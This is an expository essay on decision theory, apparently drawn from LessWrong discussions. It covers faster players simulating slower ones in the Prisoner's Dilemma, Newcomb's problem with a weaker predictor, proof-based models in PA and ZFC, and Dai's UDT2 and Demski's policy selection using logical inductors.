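Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, doubted that the second player's calculation would produce a single move. He argued that if the first player's move depends on the second player's, the calculation should produce a function of the second player's move. Suppose the first player cooperates only if it can establish that the second player will copy it. A second player that analyses this program learns that it will get 3 by copying and 1 by always defecting. Here *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so it copies. It is certain how the first player will respond, and it still has a good reason to cooperate.

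Dai replied that a faster player can keep simulating the slower one until the slower one runs out of time and has to output something. This is true of any program with a time limit. But running a program once shows only what it does with one input, and the slower player's input includes information about the faster player. To find out whether the slower player's move depends on that information, the faster player would have to run the program again with a different description of itself, or work out how the program uses the description. Dai's principle therefore holds for an agent that learns the final move and keeps it fixed while comparing responses. An agent with enough computing power to simulate the other player could also learn what the move depends on.

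If the first player cooperates only with players that will copy its move, and never makes a mistake, a second player whose simulation ends in cooperation can infer that it will copy. To consider defecting, it must then suppose something it can already prove false. Schwarz raised this difficulty about FDT, and a faster computer makes it worse because the second player then knows which supposition is false.

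Nesov also objected that exact simulation is a crude method. One can prove things about a program without running it, even if it would run forever. For example, a program that starts at 0 and keeps adding 2 will never reach an odd number. The second player might likewise prove how the first would respond to each of its own policies. Nesov asked why the second player would provoke mutual defection instead.

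Dai answered that it has no choice. He had treated the subroutine as a black box, and mutual defection follows if the subroutine runs an exact simulation. He asked what he should do if he didn't treat it as a black box. Nesov suggested treating logical uncertainty as part of the agent's preferences, which would then extend over mathematical structures, but Dai said he didn't understand this yet. Dai's conclusion is right for a UDT agent whose subroutine simulates whenever it can, but Nesov had good reason to doubt that anyone should build such an agent.

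Yudkowsky thought computing power was a "red herring", because TDT needs very little of it in simple games. In his account, an agent simulating the other player reaches its own decision inside the other's reasoning. It then supposes a value for that decision instead of computing it, which stops the regress of agents simulating each other. The agent learns what the other player would do for each value, which is the kind of answer Nesov had in mind.

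This requires the agent to find its own decision inside the other player's program. That is easy if the other player is an exact copy, but a near-copy may reason about the agent in general terms without simulating it exactly. Yudkowsky's post listed such cases among those TDT could not yet handle. Dai's players are near-copies, so Yudkowsky's method may not help them.

### When simulating is the right thing to do

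Dai didn't want a rule against simulation either. He pointed out that exact simulation is clearly appropriate in rock-paper-scissors. In that game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no cooperation to protect.

The slower player in that game benefits from being unpredictable, and participants in the thread discussed how far this is possible. One proposed a tournament for programs that can read each other's code, have no source of randomness while they run, and get exactly 100 million steps each. The suggested strategy was to write a randomly chosen number into the program and scramble it repeatedly with SHA-512, a standard function with no known shortcut for computing many repetitions. Just before time runs out, the program divides the result by 3 and uses the remainder to choose its move. An opponent with the same number of steps can't finish the calculation in time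 to respond, but an opponent with many more steps can.

*Computational Asymmetry in Strategic Bayesian Networks* (2012) presents two further games that are symmetric except for the players' computational limits. In both, the player with more computing power gets the higher payoff. This compares the two players with each other, whereas Dai compared one player's payoff with and without a faster computer. In his game both players get the same payoff, and the one with the faster computer would have done better with the old one.

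A player that simulates its opponent can still cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. Dai's second player could also copy the move it finds by simulation, but it defects because it treats the first player's move as fixed and picks the best reply.

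### How the slower player could foresee defection

Another reader later asked in the thread how, if the second player is too powerful for the first to simulate, the first player knows that the second will defect.

The first player could predict the second player's move with a short argument, without running any of the second player's program. The second player will know the first player's move and treat it as fixed. Defecting is the better reply to either move, so the second player will defect. Similarly, one can know that a strong chess player will take a free queen without being able to predict the rest of the game.

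The argument depends on the first player knowing that the second has enough computing power, will use it to simulate the first, and will then pick the best reply. Suppose the first player is unsure, and gives probability *p* to the second player copying its move and 1 − *p* to it defecting regardless. Cooperating is then worth 3*p* to the first player. Defecting is worth 1, because the second player defects in either case. The first player therefore cooperates if *p* is above a third.

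The faster computer harms its owner only when the first player would have cooperated with a slower opponent and has good enough reason to expect defection from a faster one. If the first player puts *p* at 0.5, it cooperates, and a second player that simulates it and defects gets 5, so the faster computer helps its owner. A second player that did intend to copy the first player's move would have to convince the first player of this, and the first player can't check by simulation.

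### Moving logically first

Earlier in the thread, Dai had suggested that the order of moves in time matters less than who can simulate whom. If A can simulate B but B can't simulate A, then B moves "logically first". B can treat A's decision as depending on B's, while A has to take B's decision as given.

Moving logically first is valuable in Chicken. If the slower driver is going to go straight, the faster driver can work this out and does best to swerve, so the slower driver wins at the faster one's expense. Yudkowsky compared this to letting an opponent throw the steering wheel out of the window and get away with it. In Dai's Prisoner's Dilemma, the slower player also moves logically first but gains nothing, because the other player's best reply to either move is to defect.

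Other participants gave examples in which it is better to go second. A commander who knows the enemy's plan has an advantage, and a buyer and seller who are both unsure of the market price may each want the other to name a figure first. Yudkowsky didn't think a fixed logical order could be the answer, because he argued that if both players want to move logically first, probably neither will.

Dai gave another example in which an agent gains by not responding to others, this time with no difference in computing power. You submit a program to a contest that already contains two TDT programs. The organiser picks two of the three to play a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 5 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 6 to a lone defector, whose partner gets 0. The TDT programs have read your program but don't know whether they are facing it or each other.

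If you submit a CDT program, it will defect. A TDT program that is picked to play has an even chance of facing yours. It gets 2.5 on average by cooperating, because the other TDT program will cooperate too, and only 1 by defecting. So the TDT programs cooperate, and your program gets 6 if it plays, whereas a TDT program in its place would have got 5.

Yudkowsky replied that a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it would do just as well, and nobody would call the cardboard more rational than its opponents. Whoever submits it has to predict how the TDT programs will respond, which is the kind of reasoning TDT recommends. He also suggested that the TDT programs might defect whenever someone submits a CDT program. They would each get 1.5 less on average when they play, but the CDT program would get 1, so you would do better to submit TDT and get 5. Whether they could deter you depends on whether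 your choice or their policy comes logically first, and Yudkowsky said he had no general answer to that.

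## Newcomb's problem with a predictor weaker than the agent

In Dai's game, a faster computer hurts its owner because the other player foresees how the owner will use it. The same can happen in Newcomb's problem, with the predictor in place of the other player. The computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed this version, called "agent simulates predictor" (ASP), in April 2010 on a mailing list about decision theory. Vladimir Slepnev published it on LessWrong in 2011, with his own formal model, in *Example decision theory problem*.

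The boxes hold the same amounts as before. The predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power, rather than running the agent's program in full. The agent follows UDT and can run the predictor's whole program.

The agent runs the predictor's program and learns the amount X in the opaque box, which is either $0 or $1,000,000. Taking only the opaque box gets the agent X, and taking both gets it X + $1,000. The agent has worked out X as a mathematical fact and gives it the same value whichever act it considers, so it takes both boxes.

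The predictor can follow this argument without knowing what X is. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. An agent too slow to simulate the predictor, but confident that the prediction would be right, would have taken only the opaque box and got $1,000,000.

Simulating the predictor is similar to looking inside the box. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) leaves the $1,000, because it chooses a policy for everything it might see, and the policy of taking only the full large box earns the million. In the Agent Simulates Predictor problem (ASP), the agent calculates the contents instead of seeing them, and UDT does update on its own calculations.

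Some readers thought the problem was badly posed. One complained that it assumes the predictor both does and doesn't predict correctly, since the predictor foresees the agent's choice, yet the agent treats the prediction as the same whatever it chooses. But the prediction is correct, because the predictor expects two-boxing and the agent two-boxes. Another reader asked what the predictor does if it can't prove anything about the agent's choice. If it leaves the opaque box empty in that case, the agent again takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

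The same reader suggested that the agent could do better by simulating more. It would simulate the whole situation twice, once with a version of itself that two-boxes for the reason above and once with a version that one-boxes "for whatever reason". The one-boxing version earns more, so the real agent would one-box too. But the agent can also work out how the predictor responded to its real program, and given that response, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. Comparing the two versions helps only if the agent acts on the comparison and ignores what it knows about the box.

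### Two models built from proofs

We can make the argument exact by replacing the agent and the predictor with programs that search for proofs. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can describe the run of any program step by step. ZFC is the standard set of axioms for set theory, in which mathematicians can do nearly all their work. ZFC proves everything PA proves about numbers, and it also proves that PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves is true. PA can't prove its own consistency, let alone that of ZFC.

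In both models below, one side uses the stronger axioms of ZFC but can search only through proofs up to some length. The other side uses PA but has more computing power, with no limit on proof length. No real computer could search through infinitely many proofs, so this side has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a given search will ever end.

| | Agent | Predictor | Agent gets |
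|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent trusts predictor** | ZFC, limited search | PA, unlimited search | $1,000,000 |
| **Agent simulates predictor** | PA, unlimited search | ZFC, limited search | $1,000 |

Both models depend on a lemma about programs that output either 1 or 2. Suppose ZFC has a short proof that such a program stops within a certain number of steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof that the program outputs 1 if and only if PA proves that it outputs 1.

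One direction of the lemma holds because ZFC proves that PA is sound, so if PA proves that the program outputs 1, the program does output 1. Conversely, if the program outputs 1, a line-by-line record of its run would be a proof of this in PA.

The record could take around *n*² symbols, because a run of *n* steps can leave up to *n* symbols in memory, and the record may have to copy them out at every step. The ZFC proof shows only that such a record must exist, without including it, and the proof's length grows roughly with the number of digits in *n*. Similarly, you can know that a reliable calculator will show the correct product before you know what the product is.

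### An agent that trusts the predictor

In the first model, the predictor searches PA for a proof that the agent takes one box or a proof that it takes both. It then fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, depending on which it finds.

The agent first searches ZFC for a proof that one of its two actions leads to $1,001,000, then for a proof that one leads to $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. As soon as it finds a proof, it takes that action. If it finds no proof, it takes both boxes.

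By the lemma, ZFC has a short proof that if the agent takes one box, PA proves that it does. The predictor would then find the proof and fill the box. So ZFC quickly proves that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 and, by the same reasoning, that two-boxing leads to $1,000.

The agent first searches for a proof that an action leads to $1,001,000, and finds none. If it found a proof that two-boxing led to that amount, it would two-box, and ZFC could also prove that it got only $1,000. ZFC would then be inconsistent, but the argument assumes that it is consistent. On the next search, the agent finds the proof that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, so it takes one box. The predictor, which can follow the agent's whole run, has filled that box.

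The order of the searches protects the agent from a well-known problem. If an agent is going to two-box, the statement "the agent one-boxes" is false, so anything follows from it. Slepnev's example, in *What about the prisoner's dilemma?*, is that a different choice would have made Santa appear. Vladimir Nesov's *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012) describes how this could go wrong in Newcomb's problem. An agent might first find proofs that one-boxing leads to $0 and that two-boxing leads to $1,000. It would then two-box, and this choice would make the statement "one-boxing leads to $0" true. An agent that searches for the highest payoffs first takes one box before it looks for a proof about $0.

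### An agent that simulates the predictor

The next model swaps the two systems, so that the predictor searches ZFC up to a limit and the agent searches PA without a limit. The agent follows the same rule as before. This model is very close to Slepnev's from 2011.

The predictor's search is finite, so PA can describe all of it and prove what is in the opaque box. If the box is full, the agent's first search finds a proof that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000, and the agent takes both boxes. If the box is empty, the searches for proofs of $1,001,000 and $1,000,000 fail. The agent then finds a proof that two-boxing leads to $1,000 and again takes both boxes.

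ZFC can prove all of this quickly by checking both cases, without working out which one holds. The predictor therefore finds a proof that the agent takes both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

The swap changes what the agent can find out about the prediction. In the trusting model, the agent can't reproduce the predictor's search, so it can prove only that the predictor will have foreseen whatever it does. In its reasoning, the contents of the box therefore depend on its choice. In the simulating model, the agent proves outright what the box contains, so it no longer treats the contents as dependent on its choice.

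### Whether the agent has reason to trust the predictor

One can defend two-boxing in the simulating model. PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, and an inconsistent system proves everything. If ZFC were inconsistent, the predictor might prove that the agent takes both boxes no matter what the agent was going to do. An agent that can't rule this out has some excuse for taking the certain $1,000.

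The commenter who raised this defence still worried about how the agent reaches its decision. The agent proves that one-boxing leads to $0 but not that it leads to $1,000,000, so its reasoning favours two-boxing for a reason unrelated to doubt about the predictor. If it merely doubted the predictor, we would expect it to prove nothing about the payoff from one-boxing. Or it might prove both results, and we could then dismiss them as consequences of a false assumption.

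Stronger axioms would not help this agent either. Even if it had ZFC as well as its unlimited search, it would still work out what was in the box and prove that taking both boxes was worth $1,000 more.

Another version, based on an idea by the researcher Jessica Taylor, removes the limits on proof length. The side with ZFC gets an ordinary halting oracle. The other side gets a stronger oracle, which can also answer questions about programs that use a halting oracle. This side reasons in PA with extra axioms, which are all the true statements of the form "every number has property P", where a computer can check P for any single number. One example is "no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA".

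The lemma still holds for the extended system. ZFC proves that the system is sound, and the system can prove every true statement built from these "all numbers" claims with "and", "or" and "not". This is because every true "all numbers" claim is an axiom, and some particular number refutes each false one. As before, the agent one-boxes if it has ZFC and the predictor has the stronger oracle, and two-boxes if they swap.

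This version weakens the defence of two-boxing. If ZFC is consistent, the claim that no number encodes a contradiction in ZFC is one of the extra axioms, so the two-boxing agent knows that the predictor's system is consistent and still takes both boxes. Part of the defence survives, because a consistent system can still prove false statements. The agent would need to know that ZFC is right about the agent's own choice, and it can't derive that from its axioms.

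### Three ways of computing less

If the agent loses $999,000 because it worked out the prediction, the obvious remedy is for it to compute less. It could avoid proving what is in the box, prove it but not use the proof, or decide before proving it.

A designer can prevent the agent from producing the proof by limiting the length of the proofs it searches. The limit has to be high enough for the short argument that the predictor will be right, but too low for a simulation of the predictor, so a limit that works for one predictor may not work for another. The limit also makes the agent worse at other tasks, such as rock-paper-scissors, where it would lose its advantage over weaker players.

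In one variant of the Agent Simulates Predictor problem (ASP), the agent must submit a correct simulation of the predictor along with its choice of boxes, and gets nothing if the simulation is wrong. An agent that never simulates the predictor therefore earns $0. To earn the million, an agent has to produce the simulation without letting the result affect its choice of boxes.

In the 2011 thread under *Example decision theory problem*, a reader asked what would happen if the agent proved that using any proof longer than some length N would earn it only $1,000. Another participant replied that the agent could prove this, but that the existing decision theory gave it no way to respond. He thought the problem was using the long proof rather than generating it. An agent that generated the proof and then ignored it would succeed, but nobody had yet written a decision rule for choosing which proofs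 to use.

The reader then suggested letting proofs take their own length as a premise, so that the payoff from relying on a proof would depend on its length. Both the agent and the predictor could establish that any proof above a certain length leads to $1,000 or nothing, so the agent would choose a shorter one that leads to $1,000,000. The reader had no idea whether this was correct. Slepnev answered that he would like a decision theory that did such things automatically when the situation called for it, but the one in his formalisation didn't.

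Slepnev's agent considers everything it can prove within its limit about the payoffs of its actions, then takes the action with the highest proven payoff. A proof that using long proofs leaves it worse off would not change its choice, because that proof is not about the payoff of either action. Ordinary logic doesn't help, because a long proof that the box is empty establishes that fact as well as a short one does. But the length of a proof affects whether the predictor can follow the agent's reasoning. To take this into account, the agent would have to treat using a proof as a decision.

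The agent's remaining option is to decide before working out the prediction. Nesov suggested that the agent could choose using only a small fraction of its resources, so that the predictor had a chance of following its reasoning. In a 2012 post, he tried to combine this with what he called the diagonal step, in which an agent makes a prediction impossible by promising to falsify it.

In his version of ASP, the predictor tries to prove that the agent one-boxes, and predicts two-boxing if it fails. If the agent proves within its first M steps of reasoning that the predictor predicts one-boxing, it takes both boxes. The predictor would then have proved something false, so the agent can't find such a proof in those steps if both proof systems are sound. But it may still be able to prove the statement that supports one-boxing in the trusting model, which is that if the agent takes one box, the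 predictor will have predicted that it would.

Dai didn't see how this could work. If the predictor expects one-boxing, a simulation of the predictor is a proof of this, and an agent that goes through all proofs up to a sufficient length will find it. The diagonal step could prevent this only by making the predictor expect something else. Nesov replied that the agent finds the conditional statement early and acts on it before reaching the simulation, and that M is tiny compared with the number of steps the agent could have taken. On this account, the early decision earns the million, and the diagonal step only keeps the agent from learning the prediction before it decides.

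Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to avoid predicting. Nesov said that he was not proposing a complete algorithm, and suggested that an agent might avoid predicting all sorts of facts outright, provided it could still predict them assuming it took a particular action. He listed as an open problem a formal analysis of ASP, with a proof that the agent takes one box and that the predictor predicts this.

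Deciding early has an advantage over a fixed limit on computation, because the agent keeps its computing power for problems where simulation helps. In the variant that requires a simulation, the agent could choose its boxes first and then run the predictor. But it has to recognise early that it should stop calculating on this problem. Later work on choosing a policy before finishing a calculation tries to explain how it could do this.

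### Whether the problem is fair

No decision theory can do well on every problem, because someone can always invent a problem that penalizes agents for using it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a problem that rewards only agents that choose the first option in alphabetical order. They consider Newcomb's problem fair, because the prediction depends on what the agent chooses and not on how it reaches the choice.

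*Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem*, a LessWrong question, points out that this defence doesn't seem to cover ASP. The predictor can foresee an agent's choice only if the agent's algorithm is simple enough. Suppose one agent takes one box after a short argument, and another does so after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow. Both make the same choice, but the first gets $1,000,000 and the second gets nothing. ASP therefore looks unfair by the standard that Yudkowsky and Soares apply to Newcomb's problem.

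One reply is that the predictor responds only to the choice it can foresee, not to the agent's computing power. An agent gets the million if the predictor can tell that it will one-box, whether its computer is vast or tiny. An agent that wants to maximise its payoff would have to give up that aim to win the alphabetical contest, whereas in ASP it only has to reach the profitable choice in a way the predictor can follow.

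This reply is convincing only if the predictor would have responded differently to a different agent. A critic of the problem joked about a "predictor" whose only instruction is to defect, with a comment in the code that it defects only because it knows the other player will. No agent could do better against that program by being more predictable. The predictors in the proof models meet the condition, because they would fill the box if they found a proof of one-boxing.

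Another reply is to consider a long series of ASP problems. In each round, the predictor has enough computing power to work out what happened in all the earlier rounds, and uses that record to estimate what the agent will do next. If the agent keeps taking one box, the predictor will come to expect it, whatever the agent's code. The problem then meets the original standard of fairness, because only the agent's policy matters.

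The series also changes the agent's incentives. Two-boxing earns an extra $1,000, but if it leads the predictor to expect two-boxing in the next round, it costs the agent about $1,000,000. An agent that cares even a hundredth as much about the next round as about this one should therefore take one box. But if both sides know which round is the last, the agent has no such reason to one-box in that round. The predictor can foresee this, so one-boxing in the round before gains the agent nothing later, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Drescher's problem has only one round, so the predictor has a record to learn from only if it has worked out what the agent would do in similar problems.

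Participants in the fairness thread also discussed whether excluding ASP would be useful. The questioner thought some unfairness was part of dealing with other agents, since being too rational can give others a reason to act against you. Another participant replied that ASP doesn't seem impossible to solve, so there was little reason to define a class of problems that left it out. The questioner at first suspected that a theory that did well in ASP would do badly elsewhere. A counterargument was that an agent could first identify which kind of problem it faced, then use the theory that suited it. This works only if the agent identifies the problem before simulating the predictor, and does so by reasoning simple enough for the predictor to follow.

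A third participant had defined three essentially equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT, covering single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in a logic of provability. ASP doesn't fit any of them because it depends on ordinary programs with limited time, and he had found no definition of fairness that covered these. According to another reply, some formal definitions of fairness include ASP, so whether the problem counts as fair depends on the definition.

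## Choosing a policy before computing the rest

Nesov suggested that an agent facing a weak predictor should choose its boxes early, but he left open how the agent would know to stop calculating.

One answer is for the agent to choose a policy early on instead of an act. It uses a little computation to choose a rule for how to use whatever it computes later. It can then simulate the predictor, because the rule already determines what it will do with the result. Dai proposed an agent of this kind in 2011, and Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) gave a more precise version.

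### Dai's UDT2

Dai proposed UDT2 on the decision theory mailing list and later reposted the proposal in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. He wanted it to handle a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a faster player simulates a slower one. Player A must move within 10¹⁰⁰ steps of computation, and player B has vastly more.

A UDT2 agent chooses which program to become and how long to compute before becoming it. A subroutine keeps refining the agent's estimates about mathematics. At regular intervals, the agent interrupts the subroutine, estimates the expected payoff of becoming each possible program at that moment, and becomes the one with the highest. One candidate program runs the subroutine for another interval and then repeats the comparison, so the agent weighs further computation against its other options.

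For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Dai suggested a program K that simulates the original A and B, and cooperates if and only if both turn themselves into K within some time limit. If A becomes K and B discovers this by simulation, B can prove that A will defect unless B also becomes K in time. B gets a payoff of 3 by becoming K and at most 1 otherwise, so it becomes K. B's simulation does no harm here, because it shows that A is following a rule that depends on B's choice instead of making a fixed move.

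K has to finish within A's 10¹⁰⁰ steps, and it may have to simulate both agents right up to the time limit. The limit must therefore be well below 10¹⁰⁰ steps, so B has to become K before it has done more computing than A can simulate. K also shares a weakness with CliqueBot. If A and B independently pick versions of K with different time limits, neither finds the program it is looking for, and both defect. B can avoid this by simulating A first and adopting A's version, if A chooses early enough.

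K works much like a contract that both players sign. A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, develops a similar idea in which the contract is itself an agent. The parties can use what they know to decide whether to sign. The contract then follows a single policy across all their situations, and that policy can depend on who has signed.

In April 2010, Dai had also found two versions of Newcomb's problem in which the agent's payoff depends on how it reaches its choice. In one, the predictor simulates the agent exactly for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and predicts one-boxing only if the simulation has chosen one box by then. The agent can run for 10²⁰⁰ steps, but if it takes 10¹⁵⁰ steps to decide to one-box, it finds the box empty.

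In the other, the agent picks one of a million boxes. The predictor uses 10¹⁰⁰ steps, with any shortcuts it can find, to guess the agent's pick, and puts $1 million in each of the others. The agent has slightly more steps than the predictor and wants its choice to be hard to predict, so choosing by a short argument would be a mistake.

Dai believed that UDT2 solved both problems, as well as Drescher's, but he left out the details. He thought it would also solve the problem of the two numbered copies, as long as the subroutine treats one copy's choice of program as evidence about the other's. But he didn't specify how the subroutine forms its estimates or explain why they would be any good at the first interruption. When he reposted the proposal, he wrote that he was "not very happy with it currently".

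### Prices for mathematical sentences

Demski's method replaces Dai's subroutine with a logical inductor, an algorithm that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced in 2016. The inductor sets prices from $0 to $1 for shares in mathematical sentences. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%.

At each stage of the algorithm, a theorem prover adds to a list of proven sentences, and a growing collection of simple programs, called traders, buys and sells shares. The algorithm chooses prices so that no trader that runs fast enough can increase its profits without limit while risking only a limited amount.

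If shares in the statement that a far-off digit of pi is 7 kept selling for 20 cents, a trader that sold one for every such digit would make money, because only about one digit in ten is a 7. The price therefore settles near 10 cents, unless some fast trader can spot a pattern in the digits. Once the theorem prover has calculated a digit, the price of its share goes to $1 if the digit is 7 and to $0 if it isn't.

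Prices can also represent logical correlation. Suppose two programs have different text but always make the same move. If a share in "the first cooperates" costs 70 cents and a share in "the second cooperates" costs 40 cents, a trader can sell the first share, buy the second, and keep 30 cents whatever the programs do. Such gaps can't keep appearing, because the trader's profits would then grow without limit, so the two prices converge. The price of "both cooperate" converges with them for the same reason.

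Suppose all three prices are 50 cents. Dividing the price of "both cooperate" by the price of "the first cooperates" gives a probability of 1 that the second program cooperates if the first does. A similar calculation gives a probability of 0 that it cooperates if the first defects. Now suppose the theorem prover later runs both programs and finds that they cooperate, so all three prices rise to $1. The probability that the first program defects is now zero, so the prices no longer imply anything about what the second would do in that case, and the correlation from the earlier stage is lost.

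The algorithm's guarantees hold only in the long run. Its early prices may be badly wrong, and it is far too slow to use in practice.

### Demski's algorithm

Demski considers a sequence of decision problems. In problem *n*, the agent has time to run the inductor to stage *n*. A function *f* picks out an earlier stage, *f*(*n*), which keeps growing as *n* grows but does so more slowly. If *f*(*n*) is the base-10 logarithm of *n*, for example, an agent with time for a million stages chooses its policy at stage 6. The agent follows these steps:

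1. Run the inductor to stage *f*(*n*).
2. For each policy on a list, use the prices at that stage to estimate the payoff from adopting it. A policy is a program that takes the prices at stage *n* as input and outputs an act.
3. Adopt the policy with the highest estimate. On rare occasions, adopt a policy picked pseudorandomly instead.
4. Run the inductor on to stage *n*, feed the new prices to the policy, and perform the act it outputs.

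The occasional pseudorandom choice, known as exploration, stops the agent from getting stuck with a false belief. Suppose it can take either $5 or $10 but starts out convinced that taking the $10 leads to a loss. Without exploration, it would always take the $5 and never discover its mistake.

Ordinary exploration causes trouble in Newcomb's problem, as Demski noted in an earlier post, *Predictable Exploration*. It teaches the agent only what happens when it acts unpredictably. If the agent one-boxes on a whim, the predictor won't have expected it, and the box will be empty. In policy selection, the exploration is unpredictable only relative to stage *f*(*n*). A predictor that computes for longer can foresee it, so the agent learns what happens when it predictably one-boxes.

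The list of policies also has to grow slowly. If the list is long and its policies are poorly understood, the early prices probably overestimate the payoff of the policy that looks best. If the list grows slowly enough, a trader can profit by betting against the top-ranked policies, and its bets correct the estimates. Demski thinks some rate of growth would work but didn't calculate it.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, asked in the comments how this differed from UDT2. Demski couldn't think of a problem that his method would get right and UDT2 would get wrong. But his method can be defined precisely, and the function *f* determines how much of its later knowledge the agent ignores when it chooses a policy.

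### The weak predictor again

To apply this to Newcomb's problem with a weak predictor, suppose the predictor can run the inductor past stage *f*(*n*) but not close to stage *n*. The predictor can then work out which policy the agent adopts, and the agent can later work out exactly what the predictor did.

An agent that compared its acts at stage *n* would already know what was in the box and would take both boxes. At stage *f*(*n*), the prices don't yet reflect the prediction, but they do reflect that the predictor will be able to follow the choice of policy, so a policy of one-boxing has a high estimated payoff. The agent adopts it, and the predictor fills the box. When the agent reaches stage *n*, it can see that taking both boxes would get it another $1,000, but its policy still outputs "one box".

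The best policy depends on how the predictor responds to uncertainty. Demski considers a predictor that fills the box if it is at least 95% confident of one-boxing, and another that puts in an amount proportional to its confidence. An agent can one-box with a chosen probability by basing its act on sentences that look random to the predictor. With the usual amounts in the boxes, and a predictor that estimates the probability correctly, the average payoffs are:

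| Chance that the agent one-boxes | Predictor fills the box at 95% confidence | Predictor fills it in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 95% | $1,000,050 | $950,050 |
| 94% | $60 | $940,060 |
| 0% | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Against the first predictor, the agent does best by one-boxing 95% of the time, or slightly more often in case the predictor's estimate is a little low. The extra $50 is the expected value of a 5% chance at an additional $1,000. Against the second predictor, the agent does best by always one-boxing.

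Early prices succeed here where a short search for proofs would not. Suppose the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic, and the predictor uses the same axioms plus the claim that they are consistent. An agent that stopped its search very early could prove that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, but it would also be limited to a short search in every other problem. It would have to recognise a good moment to stop in order to search further only when that helps. A commenter under *Predictable Exploration* argued that there probably isn't one, because the agent would have to stop early enough to prove that the predictor could still follow it, yet late enough to prove that the predictor makes no mistakes.

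The obstacle is a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Under the ordinary theorem, a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only if it can already prove P. A consistent system therefore can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable, let alone those of a stronger system. A logical inductor doesn't need to prove that a stronger system is reliable. If that system's results keep turning out true, traders that bet on them make money, and the inductor's prices come to reflect those results in advance.

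### Policies for other games

Choosing a policy early does not have to make the agent worse at games where computing power helps. In rock-paper-scissors, its policy can be to predict the opponent's move at stage *n* and play the move that beats it.

Policy selection could also help the faster player in Dai's Prisoner's Dilemma. At stage *f*(*n*), that player hasn't yet simulated the slower player, so copying the slower player's move may still look better than always defecting. The slower player can't run the faster player's whole program, but it may be able to run it up to stage *f*(*n*) and check that it follows the chosen policy from then on. This would give the slower player a reason to trust the faster one, which it didn't have when it knew only that the faster player would simulate it.

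When both players move at once, Demski suggests a policy called NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly above its estimate of the probability that the other player cooperates. If NicerBot matched that probability exactly, and the payoffs were 0, 1, 3 and 5, a player who cooperates with probability *p* would get 1 + 3*p* − *p*² on average. This rises steadily to 3 when *p* is 1, so the other player does best by always cooperating. The small addition is meant to make two NicerBots drift towards full cooperation instead of settling at a lower level.

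The addition also makes NicerBot slightly exploitable. If it adds one percentage point, a player who cooperates 99% of the time gets 3.02, because NicerBot still cooperates every time. Two NicerBots are therefore not in equilibrium, though Demski thought it plausible that play would stay close to that point. *Predictable Exploration* describes a worse problem. A clever opponent might teach the agent to be generous by defecting against NicerBot and cooperating only with more generous policies. If two agents each try to settle their policies first, both may lose out, as in the bargaining game of the next section.

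Demski had become more doubtful about such games by 2019. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, he argued that UDT offers no conceptual tools for coordination between several agents. One hope had been that a UDT agent could choose a policy that gives others an incentive to cooperate, and another that it could treat its own cooperation as evidence that other UDT agents would cooperate. He no longer expected either to work without another conceptual breakthrough, and he linked the failure to UDT's difficulties with logical uncertainty.

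Policy selection can also lead an agent to ignore a correlation when it should. In XOR blackmail, a predictor sends the agent a letter demanding money if exactly one of two things is true: a rare disaster has happened, or the agent would pay on receiving the letter. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there has been no disaster, so an EDT agent pays. But if the disaster has a 1% chance and the letter demands $1,000, a policy of paying costs the agent $1,000 in 99% of cases and doesn't change the chance of disaster. Prices from before the letter arrives reflect this, so policy selection comes to favour refusing.

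### How early to choose

Counterfactual mugging with a logical coin shows why the choice of *f* matters. The amounts are the same as before, but the outcome depends on a mathematical fact, such as whether some distant digit of pi is even, instead of a coin toss. If the digit is even (heads), the predictor asks for $100, and if it is odd (tails), the predictor may pay $10,000.

Let *p* be the price at stage *f*(*n*) of "the digit is even". A policy of paying is worth 10,000 × (1 − *p*) − 100*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 100/101, or about 99 cents. If the inductor can't calculate the digit by stage *f*(*n*), the price is about 50 cents and the agent adopts the policy of paying. If the inductor can calculate the digit by then, and it is even, the price is close to $1 and the agent refuses.

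A designer who wants the agent to pay when the coin is easier to compute can choose a function *f* that grows more slowly. But suppose the coin is whether 1,009 is prime. If the prices don't yet settle that question, they probably don't settle much other elementary arithmetic either, and the agent will use the same prices to choose its policy for everything else. Demski regards this as a real trade-off. An agent that pays on easy coins has to take crazier possibilities seriously, and a slower function also delays its reaching sensible policies. He objects that policy selection gives no guidance on which function to use.

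Sometimes there may be no right stage at which to choose a policy. Demski imagines a designer who wants an agent to plant flowers. The designer gives the agent arbitrary goals and runs it only if it will predictably plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it would rather plant them than never exist. If it doesn't yet know whether it exists, it would adopt the policy of planting them. But an agent that starts with axioms about itself or information from its senses may infer that it exists before it can choose any policy sensibly, and then it has no reason to plant the flowers.

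Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for problems like counterfactual mugging at the start and settle its response as soon as it found one. Demski replied that the earliest prices wouldn't be good enough for the agent to detect such problems or work out how to respond.

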